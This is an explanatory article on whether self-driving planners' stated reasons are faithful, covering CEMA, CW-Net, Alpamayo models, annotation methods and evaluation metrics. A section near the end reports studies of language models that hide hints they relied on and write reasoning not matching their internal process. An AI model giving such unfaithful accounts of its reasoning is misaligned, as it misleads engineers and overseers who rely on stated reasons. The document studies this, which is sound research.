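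In another situation, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the display indicated that it wasn't. Follow-up analysis showed that a backup safety system had been stopping the car, and MIT News reports that the planner's trajectory would have led to a collision. After seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

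The cyclist case also shows that an explanation can be faithful to the planner and still give the wrong reason for the car's motion. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but here the car braked because of software outside the planner. The road tests also used a program from *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), designed to turn a planner's rough trajectory into one that is safe, comfortable and physically possible. If that program slows the car, CW-Net's concepts don't explain why.

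The evidence from the car is also limited. Kenny and colleagues describe three situations with an experienced safety driver and report interviews with four safety drivers and one engineer. In the third situation, which involved the concept "close to another vehicle", they used a less faithful version of CW-Net that computed the concepts in parallel with the decision. An online study of 120 people more broadly supports the claim that the explanations help people predict the car. MIT News reports that CW-Net significantly improved non-experts' predictions in online studies based on real situations from Las Vegas.

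Still, the cone and cyclist cases are a different kind of evidence from ratings of how good a sentence sounds. In both cases, the driver already had a plausible explanation, and the display helped show that it was wrong.

### What the guarantee costs

All these systems have a fixed vocabulary. Kenny and colleagues used lists of eight and ten concepts. CEMA's factors describe only how vehicles move and what maneuvers they make, so at the crosswalk it could mention the braking van but not the pedestrian. Leaving out the pedestrian would also distort the rest of the explanation. If vans tend to brake when pedestrians are waiting, CEMA's regression would attribute some of the pedestrian's effect to the van.

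To use a larger vocabulary, CEMA would need a simulator in which pedestrians behave realistically, and CW-Net would need labeled examples of each new concept. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that CEMA can work with any system that has a suitable simulator, including trained neural networks. For a network that drives from camera images, however, the simulator would also have to generate realistic images for each alternative. In CEMA's tests, the car was given every vehicle's exact position and speed, so the tests didn't include mistakes like the phantom stopped vehicle.

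Using a language model to turn the computed cause into more natural prose adds another problem, because the model can make things up. Gyevnar and colleagues avoided this step partly for that reason. They did give GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, written descriptions of their four scenes and ask it for the causes. They report that it identified the right causes in two of the four. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and it had to find the causes itself, so the test doesn't measure how often a current model would distort a cause it was given.

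One of the answers they counted as correct still shows what such a distortion could look like. GPT-3.5 said the car had most likely changed lanes to avoid a collision with the slowing vehicle. But CEMA had found no collisions in its simulations of that scene, and the main benefit of changing lanes was a shorter trip. If a language model turned "saves time; vehicle ahead decelerates" into "moving left to avoid the slowing vehicle", a passenger could easily mistake an efficient maneuver for a safety measure. SimpleNLG's sentences are stiffer, but they avoid that risk because the program can't add a purpose that CEMA didn't compute.

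## Reasoning written before the maneuver

SimpleNLG writes its sentence after the planner has finished. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can write the reason first and then compute the trajectory from both the images and the sentence. If a VLA writes "slowing for the pedestrian" before it plans to brake, the sentence may be one cause of the braking.

The idea comes from language models, which solve many problems better when they write out intermediate steps before an answer. *Alpamayo-R1* gives several arguments for doing the same in a car. A model can work through alternative outcomes in words before it selects a trajectory. Other software can check those words while the car is driving, and people can read them. Developers can also score them during training, which gives the model more to learn from than recorded trajectories alone.

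### From commentary to reasoning

The British company Wayve launched LINGO-1 in September 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it could answer customers' questions and explain the reasoning behind its driving. But LINGO-1 commented on the driving without controlling the car, so its explanations were rationalizations.

Its successor, LINGO-2, could also drive, including following a route, changing lanes and stopping at red lights. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, a vision model turned the camera images into tokens, the small units that a language model processes and generates. The language model used these tokens and the car's speed and route to predict a trajectory. It produced a commentary only after that prediction, so the commentary could not affect the trajectory it described.

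DriveLM, a dataset that Sima and colleagues published in 2024, puts the reasoning before the maneuver. It links questions about a scene into a chain that runs from perception through prediction to planning, so each answer can inform the next. At the crosswalk, a model would answer what is at the curb, then whether the pedestrian is likely to step out, and then what the car should do. But a model can answer all these questions well and still drive in a way that contradicts its answers, unless its design or training connects the two.

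### How the reason reaches the trajectory

Alpamayo-R1 makes that connection by treating each driving scene as one sequence, with the camera images first, then the car's recent motion, the written reason and the trajectory. Each part can depend on everything before it. In NVIDIA's tests, the images came from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and each image took up about 160 tokens. The reason takes up about 40 tokens, enough for a sentence or two.

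Let o stand for the images and ego history, R for the reason, and a for the planned accelerations and curvatures. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the labeled reason and the recorded driving together:

p(R, a | o) = p(R | o) × p(a | o, R)

The reason can influence the driving through the last factor. But the equation is a general rule of probability, so it holds even if R has no influence. If the images and ego history already contain everything the network uses to plan, p(a | o, R) equals p(a | o).

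The attached network that produces the trajectory, called the decoder, uses a method known as flow matching. In training, it receives a mixture of a recorded value and random noise, and learns to predict the difference between the two. Suppose the recorded acceleration is −1.5 m/s² and the noise is 0.5. The correct prediction is −1.5 − 0.5 = −2.0. On the road, where there is no recorded value, the decoder starts from noise and takes ten small steps:

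new a = old a + 0.1 × v(old a, o, R)

Here v is the decoder's prediction. If v is −2.0 at every step, each step subtracts 0.2, and the acceleration goes from 0.5 to −1.5. Holding it there would slow the car from 40 to 15 km/h in a little under five seconds. The reason can affect every step because v takes R as an input. But if v were the same for "slowing for the pedestrian" and "keeping speed because the road is clear", the reason would not affect the car.

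NVIDIA also prevents the decoder's errors from changing the language model during this training. The language model learns what to write by imitating labeled reasons, so training favors a sentence that would have led to a better trajectory only if it resembles the label. A later training stage rewards agreement between the words and the trajectory.

### Keeping the future out of the labels

The language model imitates its labels, so their quality matters a great deal. *Alpamayo-R1* finds three faults in earlier datasets. Some reasons, such as advice to be cautious, were too vague to imply a particular action. Others cited things with no clear bearing on the maneuver, such as sunny weather or wide roads. And because annotators often watched the whole video, some reasons mentioned events that hadn't happened yet when the driver acted.

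NVIDIA's alternative is the "chain of causation", a short text that links one driving decision to the things that led to it. Human annotators produce it as follows:

1. They start from a 20-second clip that contains a clear driving decision, and a keyframe that is usually half a second before the car begins to react.
2. They watch the two seconds before the keyframe and note anything that might matter, such as a pedestrian's position or the color of a traffic light.
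3. They watch the next six seconds and pick what the car did from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering or position. They can choose at most one of each.
4. They write the reason, using only what they noted in step 2 and, where relevant, the route or traffic rules.

This procedure prevents the hindsight possible in BDD-X, but it can exclude a real cause, such as a warning sign the driver passed five seconds earlier. If annotators can't find a cause in the two-second window, they mark the cause as unobserved.

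The rules also favor immediate causes over background ones. When a car stops in a queue at a red light, the annotator labels it as stopping for the car ahead. At the crosswalk, the annotator would have to choose between yielding to the pedestrian and following the van, since both are decisions about speed. The written reason could still mention the other cause, but the label can't record that either alone would have been enough.

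The full dataset has 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA aims to have people label about a tenth of the data, with a second annotator checking each label and experienced auditors reviewing a sample. Language models such as GPT-5 label the rest. They receive the video at two frames per second, along with the car's speed and path, and must also draw causes only from the two seconds before the keyframe.

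NVIDIA then used GPT-5 to grade 2,000 of these labels by answering true-or-false questions. Its answers matched those of human graders 92% of the time. The structured reasons scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. Some of that advantage comes from the grading method, because the questions cover driving decisions and causal factors, which the structured format requires and free-form text can leave out.

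These labels are still rationalizations, because the people and language models that wrote them weren't driving and had information about what the car did next. Alpamayo-R1 generates its reasons before the maneuver, but it was trained on reasons that others wrote afterwards.

A newer NVIDIA model, Alpamayo 2 Super, can produce such labels itself. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, the model normally receives the car's recorded future path for this task. Without a recording, the developer can have the model plan a trajectory, feed that back in as if it were the observed path, and ask for the reasons behind it, so the model generates its justification after the plan.

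### What the reasons added to the driving

To find out whether the reasons improved the driving, NVIDIA compared three versions of the model trained on the same video segments. One produced only a trajectory, another wrote simple action words before the trajectory, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and the third wrote full reasons before it. The table shows their minADE over six seconds in meters, with six planned trajectories per scene.

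| Test | Trajectory only | Action words first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, small model, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary scenes, larger model, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary scenes, small model, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Difficult scenes, small model, with route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 12%" better planning comes from the last row. Gains in ordinary scenes were smaller, between about 2% and 7%. Giving the small model its route, without any reasons, reduced the error by 14%.

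The middle column is the most informative because it shows that action words alone, which give no reasons, produced just over half of the improvement in the difficult scenes. The full reasons did better in every row, so the extra text seems to have helped. But the figures have no margins of error, and some differences are only two or three centimeters.

*Alpamayo-R1* also reports that, in simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The 25% reduction amounts to about one fewer scene out of 75, which could easily be chance. In a later summary of its models, NVIDIA (2026) gave the 35% figure for close encounters instead of for leaving the road.

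The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 km without reasons to 0.50 km with them. But when NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that were the car's own fault, the distance barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 km. NVIDIA also excluded incidents more than 4 meters from the car's recorded path, because the simulated images become less reliable there. This precaution is sensible, but it could hide some of the worst driving by either version.

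### Why a useful reason may not be the true one

If the improvement in planning is real, it shows that a model trained to write reasons drives better than one trained without them. The model could drive better even if its reasons were often wrong.

The action may be the only part of the sentence that helps the decoder. If the decoder relies only on the word "slowing", then "slowing for the pedestrian" and "slowing for the van" will help it equally, and the passenger will learn nothing about the cause. The results for action words make this a serious possibility.

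The benefit could also come from training, since learning to predict reasons may improve the internal values that the decoder uses. This seems to have happened with Feng's NLE-DM, where the stated reasons never reached the part of the network that chose the action. To test this explanation, researchers would have to train a model on reasons and then stop it from writing them on the road. NVIDIA's trajectory-only version doesn't provide that test, because it never learned from reasons.

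Writing also gives the model more computation. The language model runs about 40 more times to produce 40 tokens, and the decoder can use the internal values from all those runs. Some of those values might help with the trajectory whatever the words are.

Finally, varied trajectories can improve minADE. When Alpamayo generates several trajectories, it normally writes a separate reason for each, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). One reason might have the car yield and another might have it continue, which would spread out the trajectories and make one more likely to land close to the recording. But a car can follow only one trajectory. In a separate test of a small model that wrote reasons, the single most likely trajectory had an ADE of 2.12 meters before the final stage of training, more than twice the best-of-six error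 for ordinary scenes.

Writing down a true reason may not change the trajectory either, for example if the network already brakes because of the pedestrian. Driving scores therefore can't establish whether a reason is faithful, and neither can scores for the reasons themselves. On NVIDIA's benchmark for reasoning about driving, the general-purpose language model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, ahead of Alpamayo 2 Super at 0.433. The benchmark compares a model's reasons with reference answers for recorded scenes, so a model can score well without controlling a car.

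*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that imitating labeled reasons isn't enough. A model trained this way may name causes that aren't in the scene, and its trajectory may contradict its words. Changing the written reason and measuring the effect on the trajectory tests more directly whether the two are connected.

### The Alpamayo models and who sees their reasons

NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 "Alpamayo 1" in January 2026 and has since released several successors. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 1.5 in March. This model can answer questions about a scene and accept instructions such as "turn left in 200m", though in tests by Roy and colleagues it did no better with correct instructions than with wrong ones. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August, takes in views from all around the car and can draw boxes around the objects it mentions.

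| Model | Parameters | minADE, difficult scenes | Simulation score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 | not given |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 0.414 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 0.433 |

These are NVIDIA's figures, and the scenes differ from those in the 2025 paper. The big improvement came with Alpamayo 1.5, which is the same size as its predecessor. NVIDIA credits much of it to reinforcement learning, training in which the model tries responses and receives rewards for good ones. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times as large, but its planning error is only half a centimeter lower and its simulation score is within the margins of error.

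Developers outside NVIDIA got much worse results. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports a rerun of Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator. Alpamayo 1.5 had a close encounter 37% of the time and was at fault 11% of the time. The choice of scenes and settings may explain much of the difference from the 3% in the 2025 paper. Even so, developers deciding whether to use the model shouldn't treat the lower figure as a general estimate of its safety.

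The larger Alpamayo models don't run in cars. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super as an offline teacher whose outputs or internal values help train a smaller model for the car. The smaller model may learn to copy the teacher's trajectories without learning to write reasons. Even if the teacher's reasons were faithful, they might not explain the smaller model, which could produce the same trajectory in another way.

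Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model released in November, writes reasons in the car. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning in simulation improved the model's simulated driving by 48.9% over the best version without such training.

Commercial use is at an early stage. When NVIDIA (2026) announced the first models in January, it named the carmakers JLR and Lucid and the ride-hailing company Uber, but it distinguishes such companies' interest from confirmed use in production. By August, people had downloaded the models more than 600,000 times, but Marco Pavone, who directs NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle research, warned against treating downloads as evidence of production use. NVIDIA expected the first production cars with smaller models derived from Alpamayo around late 2026 or early 2027.

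For now, developers are the clearest audience for the text. NVIDIA's simulator can display a model's reasons over the video of a drive, and engineers can use them to look for the cause of a failure. NVIDIA also suggests reading the reasons aloud to passengers and answering their questions, but it doesn't name a carmaker or robotaxi company that does this with Alpamayo.

### What words cost in time and precision

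Writing out its reasoning takes up most of Alpamayo-R1's planning time. On a workstation graphics card, the model takes 99 milliseconds to get from camera images to a trajectory. Processing the images and other inputs takes 20 milliseconds, writing a 40-token reason takes 70, and producing the trajectory takes 9. Without the reason, planning takes 29 milliseconds. At 40 km/h, the car travels 1.1 meters in 99 milliseconds and 0.3 meters in 29.

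The extra 0.8 meters would rarely decide whether a car stops in time for a pedestrian. But the model already uses nearly all of the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA gives as a typical limit for real-time driving, and a single extra token, which takes about 1.75 milliseconds, would exceed it. These timings also come from a powerful workstation card, and even the much smaller Alpamayo 2 Edge takes more than 100 milliseconds on a car's own computer.

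A model can save time by writing less often. Alpamayo 2 Edge skips the text in routine driving, and AdaThinkDrive also switches between reasoning and acting directly. This could leave gaps where an investigator needs an explanation. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian at a crosswalk, it may treat the situation as routine and write nothing.

Another way is to share one written reason among all the candidate trajectories, as the 2026 latency study did when it redesigned Alpamayo 1. This removed the main bottleneck and left the decoder as the next one. But a shared reason can't explain why the car followed one trajectory rather than another. *FlashDrive* (2026) also tries to make driving VLAs faster.

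Words are also a poor fit for space and motion. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers. They point out that a trash bin and a stalled car are very different in language, but a driver has to avoid both in much the same way. One sentence can also describe stops in very different places.

Adding distances to the text would help, but numbers also take tokens. When NVIDIA had a version of Alpamayo-R1 write out the whole trajectory as tokens, that step alone took 222 milliseconds, compared with 9 for the decoder.

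Defenders of text can reply that the sentence doesn't need to contain the geometry, because the decoder also receives the images. The decoder could take the choice of maneuver from the sentence and use the images to work out exactly where and how hard to brake. This is a good answer to the complaint about precision, but it also means the decoder could produce the trajectory from the images without using the sentence. Tang and colleagues warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate part of the model produced the action.

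### Reasoning without words

Some researchers have replaced the text with visual steps. Tang and colleagues describe models that crop the important part of the image, draw boxes around objects, or predict how the scene will look a few moments later. People can still inspect these steps. An engineer could see that a predicted image shows a pedestrian stepping into the road, but couldn't tell from the image whether that prediction caused the car to brake.

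Other models reason in vectors (lists of numbers). An ordinary language model turns its internal values into text one token at a time and builds on what it has written. If those values point partly to the pedestrian and partly to the van, it may have to pick one word. A model that reasons in vectors can pass both possibilities to the next step, along with information about distance and speed that would be slow to write out.

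OneVL, one of the models in the survey, uses six such steps, four for visual information and two for language. On a driving benchmark called NAVSIM, it scored 88.84 and took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. The score was only slightly higher, but the model took about a third less time. Both times are far too long for a moving car, so the result is better evidence of how much slower it is to write out the reasoning than of what a finished system could achieve. The subtitle of *TacitVLA* (2026) states the goal more ambitiously as reasoning "without reasoning latency".

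Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful during training. A model would learn from explicit reasons and later drive with shorter text, internal vectors or no intermediate reasoning at all. If most of Alpamayo-R1's improvement came from training on reasons, a developer could keep much of that improvement while removing the 70 milliseconds the model takes to write them.

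The loss from removing the text depends on whether the text was faithful. If the written reason shaped the trajectory, removing it removes a readable part of the process that caused the maneuver. If the decoder mostly ignored it, little information about why the car braked is lost, however convincing the sentence was. Engineers could train a separate generator to translate the vectors into words, but they would have the same problem as Kim and colleagues in 2018, because nobody could give them examples of correct translations.

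## What makes an explanation plausible and what makes it faithful

To judge whether a translation of a network's internal vectors is correct, researchers need a standard for correct explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. They wrote about software that processes language, but their definitions apply equally well to driving.

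An explanation can meet either standard without the other. A log of every number in the network would leave nothing out, but no passenger could make sense of it. A separate generator trained on human explanations can produce plausible explanations that aren't faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such explanations may be the worst case when people act on them. Their example is a judge who believes the explanation for a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

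### Two cars that brake alike

Suppose two cars approach the crosswalk, this time with no van ahead. Both have slowed from 50 to 40 km/h, both plan to slow to 15, and both display "slowing for the pedestrian". The first car's driving model is responding to the pedestrian. The second car's model is only continuing its recent deceleration, and its explanation mentions the pedestrian because human explanations of such scenes usually do. The explanation is equally plausible in both cars, but it is faithful only in the first.

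Reading the sentences can't tell the cars apart. Changing the inputs can:

| Change to the inputs | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian but keep the ego history | Stops slowing | Keeps slowing |
| Keep the pedestrian but make the ego history show a steady 40 km/h | Slows down | Stays at 40 km/h |

*Position* (2026) describes a general form of this test for language models. The tester changes whatever is decisive according to the model's written reasoning, then checks whether the model's behavior changes as that reasoning implies.

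Most real models probably fall between these two cars. If removing the pedestrian raised the final planned speed from 15 to 25 km/h, the pedestrian would be only part of the reason for slowing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the process it describes loses information, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. For example, a car's explanations might be reliable for red lights but unreliable for lane changes.

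### Four faults in a stated reason

An explanation of a maneuver can go wrong in four ways, and each requires a different check.

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| It mentions something absent | "Slowing for the cyclist", with no cyclist there | Compare the sentence with the scene |
| It mentions something present that played no part | "Slowing for the pedestrian", when the car was only continuing its own deceleration | Remove the pedestrian and rerun the model |
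| It omits a real cause | "Slowing for the pedestrian", when the car would have kept its speed if the van hadn't braked | Change things the sentence doesn't mention |
| It contradicts the maneuver | "Slowing for the pedestrian", while the planned speed rises | Compare the sentence with the trajectory |

A sentence can have several of these faults at once. The second car's sentence mentions an irrelevant pedestrian and omits the real cause, the car's own recent motion. The prompts given to language models in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) include warnings against both faults.

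Omissions are the hardest flaws to find because the tester has to guess what to change. No short sentence can include everything, so a useful test also has to specify which omissions matter to the listener.

Contradictions between what a planner writes and what it plans are much easier to find. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) edited a cyclist into a recorded street scene. A planner trained to minimize trajectory error wrote that it needed to slow down, but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, but planned to steer without slowing.

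An explanation may be faithful even if it mentions something that isn't there. Suppose the model mistakes a mailbox for a pedestrian, writes "slowing for the pedestrian", and brakes because of that mistake. The explanation correctly gives the reason the car braked, even though there is no pedestrian. An engineer would want to see it because it reveals a fault in how the model recognizes objects. Grounding, which is separate from faithfulness, is whether the things an explanation mentions are really in the scene.

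This is also why Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-written correct answers to test faithfulness. A method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, but human answers reflect what the model *should* have done. In the mailbox example, a human annotator wouldn't mention a pedestrian, so the faithful explanation would score lower.

### When the words cause the maneuver

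In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the written reason can help cause the maneuver. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* describes a sentence like the one at the crosswalk as a "double promise" that the stated reason contributes to the maneuver and that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing. If both are true, the pedestrian affects the stated reason, which in turn affects the braking.

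Something that passes on a cause in this way is called a mediator. If the words are a mediator, overwriting them must change the trajectory to match. For a reason written in a single step, the condition that Foutter and colleagues set out becomes:

p(a | do(R = r′), o) = p(a | r′)

Here a is the trajectory, o is the images and ego history, R is the written reason, and r′ is its replacement. "Do" means that someone replaced the reason with r′, rather than the model writing r′ itself. The left side is the probability of a trajectory after this replacement, with the images and ego history unchanged. The right side doesn't contain o, so the images can affect the trajectory only through the words. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right". The model must then plan a right turn, and the images can't bring back the original plan.

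Taken literally, this test is too strict for driving. "Slowing for the pedestrian" doesn't specify where the crosswalk is, so a car that planned from those words alone couldn't determine where to stop. Passing the test could also be dangerous. If someone replaced the reason with "speeding up because the road is clear", a safe car would still brake for the pedestrian, and so fail the test. A more practical standard would require the words to determine the maneuver, but let the images supply the details and override the words in an emergency.

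Overwriting the model's stated reason can show that the words affect the braking, but not that the pedestrian led the model to write them. Removing the pedestrian from the image can test whether the pedestrian affects the words, but the words and the braking may both change even if neither affects the other, because both depend on the image. Showing that the pedestrian led to the words and that the words affect the braking therefore takes both tests, and driving models often do poorly on them.

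An explanation can also be faithful without influencing what the car does. CEMA, the system that reruns a planner in simulation, writes its sentences after it has computed the causes. Changing one of those sentences wouldn't affect the car, but the original could still be accurate. Writing the reason before the car acts doesn't make it faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend holding supposedly "inherently interpretable" models to the same tests as explanations produced afterwards.

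### Why consistency is not enough

Foutter and colleagues consider overwriting generally impractical as a direct training target. Consistency is easier to check. A person or another model can check whether the description fits the scene, whether the reason follows from the description, and whether the trajectory matches the stated maneuver. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to do this, but they acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

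The second car at the crosswalk shows why consistency isn't sufficient. Its explanation passes every check because the pedestrian is there, a pedestrian is a good reason to slow down, and the car slows down. Consistency checks can catch absent objects and contradictions, but they can't detect an irrelevant object or a missing cause when the rest of the explanation makes sense.

The claim that consistency is necessary also has a limit. A sentence about slowing down can't be a faithful account of speeding up. But Foutter and colleagues assume in their proof that a model whose words cause its actions will also move sensibly from one step to the next. The car that brakes for a mailbox fails the comparison with the scene, even though its words correctly explain the braking.

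### What text scores measure

The usual automatic scores compare a generated explanation with one written by a person. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how many of the generated sentence's words and short phrases also appear in the human one, and penalizes sentences that are too short. If the person wrote "because a pedestrian is crossing the road", the generated explanation "because a cyclist is crossing the road" would score about 49 out of 100, despite naming the wrong road user. "Since someone on foot has stepped out" would score zero because it shares no words with the human sentence, although it means nearly the same thing. CIDEr, the score that Kim and colleagues used, has the same weakness.

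In *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023) made two changes to the sentence generator in Kim and colleagues' 2018 design. One made the generator predict each word's part of speech, and the other penalized badly structured or unfinished sentences. They reported that the BLEU score for reasons rose by a factor of 7.7, from 0.33 to 2.53 out of 100, on BDD-X, the dataset of dashcam videos with explanations by outside observers.

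In one example, the original generator produced "because the road is", while the new one produced "because the road is clear", which matched the human's reason. The grammar improved, but neither change was designed to make the reason reflect what the controller was doing.

Kühn and colleagues also used a dataset from London with much more uniform sentences and a vocabulary of just 34 words. On this dataset, the original generator's BLEU score for reasons was 41.11, more than 120 times its score on BDD-X, and the two changes together lowered it to 37.84. The higher score on the London data probably doesn't reflect a proportional gain in faithfulness. Kühn and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU depends mainly on sentence similarity and has limited ability to compare meaning.

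Better metrics are designed to measure whether an answer is correct, however it is worded. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents 500 questions about short driving videos, each with two human answers, and a small language model, Lingo-Judge, trained to estimate whether a new answer is correct. Given the question, Lingo-Judge scores the new answer against each human answer, and the higher score counts. Across 17 models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.950 with human ratings, compared with 0.853 for CIDEr and 0.835 for BLEU.

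| Who answered | Video frames | Lingo-Judge | BLEU | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 81.8% | 10.64 | 64.45 |
| LingoQA's own model | 5 | 60.8% | 15.00 | 65.62 |
| GPT-4V | 5 | 59.6% | 6.30 | 42.82 |
| Vicuna-7B, trained on LingoQA | 0 | 38.8% | 10.1 | 51.0 |

BLEU and CIDEr both rank Vicuna, which received no images, above GPT-4V, which did. They also rank LingoQA's model above people who saw one frame. Vicuna and LingoQA's model were both trained on LingoQA and had learned its style of answering, which probably helped them. Lingo-Judge ranks all four more sensibly, but it still gives Vicuna 38.8%, which suggests that models can guess many of the answers from the question alone.

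Lingo-Judge can also rate wrong answers too highly. It rated 45.4% of the answers from a model called FUYU as correct, while human raters gave FUYU only 17.69%. Marcu and colleagues explain that long, incorrect answers may receive high ratings.

More importantly, Lingo-Judge receives neither the video nor any information about what a driving model did. It would give the same score to "slowing for the pedestrian" from either car at the crosswalk, and so would human raters, even if they watched the video. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. Raters' approval of a sentence measures its plausibility.

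A more capable judge may not solve this. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models could tell which steps in another model's written reasoning had mattered to its answer. They measured a step's importance by having the model continue many times from just before the step and just after it:

importance = P(same final answer | after the step) − P(same final answer | before the step)

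In one geometry problem, the model rechecked its work in two steps that looked very similar. The first had no effect on the probability of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Capable judges identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Extra training helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. These were small models solving math problems, but a judge reading a car's explanation faces the same difficulty, since the text may not contain the information it needs.

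### Fluent answers to black images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models need to see the road to give good answers about it. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions and answers. The study tested 12 models under 17 conditions: normal images, 15 kinds of degraded image (such as fog, motion blur and failed cameras), and completely black images.

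GPT-4o's answers to planning questions scored 75.75 out of 100 with normal images and 73.21 with black ones. Its score on questions about what other road users would do next fell only from 51.30 to 49.05. Another language model had graded these answers, so Xie and colleagues also measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving. Guessing would get about 33% of these right.

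| Model | Accuracy with normal images | Accuracy with black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People got 93.3% right with normal images. The large drops in score for LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL-72B show that some models did depend on the images. The others could use clues in the questions, which often named the camera and gave the object's position in the image. Some planning questions also had generic answers. With a blurred image, for example, GPT-4o scored 87 for an answer that included a warning that applies on almost any road, that suddenly speeding up or changing lanes could cause a collision.

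The grading was also unreliable. In one example, the grader gave an answer 86 points when it had only the correct answer for comparison. It gave the same answer 65 points when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well.

The models rarely reported that they couldn't see properly. When the question mentioned the problem with the image, accuracy usually fell, partly because some models began to answer that they couldn't tell, which would often be the better answer in a car.

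GPT-4o and the other models in DriveBench are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models use images. The problem with the scoring is likely to last longer. Anyone who reports a high score for driving explanations should also report how the same model scores with black images. Even a large drop would show only that the answers depend on the images. Most of the models in DriveBench weren't controlling a car, so there was no maneuver for their explanations to be faithful to.

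### Language models outside driving

Researchers have found similar faults in language models that solve problems in text. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that were given the correct answer as a hint and invented a derivation without mentioning the hint. It also describes other models that corrected a mistake internally but left it in their written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that an earlier study found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study used only one kind of hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites 2025 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

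In their own test, Jia and Mu inserted an error into one step of a model's correct reasoning and made the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases for school math, 22.3% for general knowledge and 40.9% for a set of harder reasoning problems. The kinds of error inserted differed between the math and the other tasks, but the pattern remained when the kinds of error were matched. The written steps therefore seem to matter more when a task is harder for the model.

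If the same is true of driving, a car's written reasons may have little effect on what it does on an empty road and more effect at a complicated intersection. The reasons would then be more informative in the situations people are most likely to ask about. A mistaken reason would also be more dangerous there, because the car would be more likely to act on it.

### Whether people need faithful explanations

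Gyevnar and colleagues object that research on explanations often focuses only on fidelity, another word for faithfulness. People understand explanations differently and care about different causes, depending on their background and situation. A fidelity score doesn't show whether an explanation is useful to the person who receives it.

They are right that faithfulness isn't enough. "Slowing because unit 4,117 became more active" could be faithful and still useless to a passenger. But their study shows why people's satisfaction can't replace faithfulness. The people who wrote the explanations had no access to any driving software, yet raters found some of the explanations highly satisfying and tended to rate longer ones higher.

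The raters also scored how well each explanation helped them judge when to trust the self-driving car. These scores correlated at 0.65 with how satisfying they found the explanation. Yet the writers knew nothing about when the software might fail, so a satisfying explanation can make people feel better able to judge a car than they are.

Even an unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this program, although the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Similarly, a car could display detailed reasons when its planner was reliable and vague ones when it wasn't, which would help a safety driver decide when to take over. But the useful part would be the information about reliability, which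 a warning light could provide without made-up reasons. An engineer who used the same display to look for a fault would be misled.

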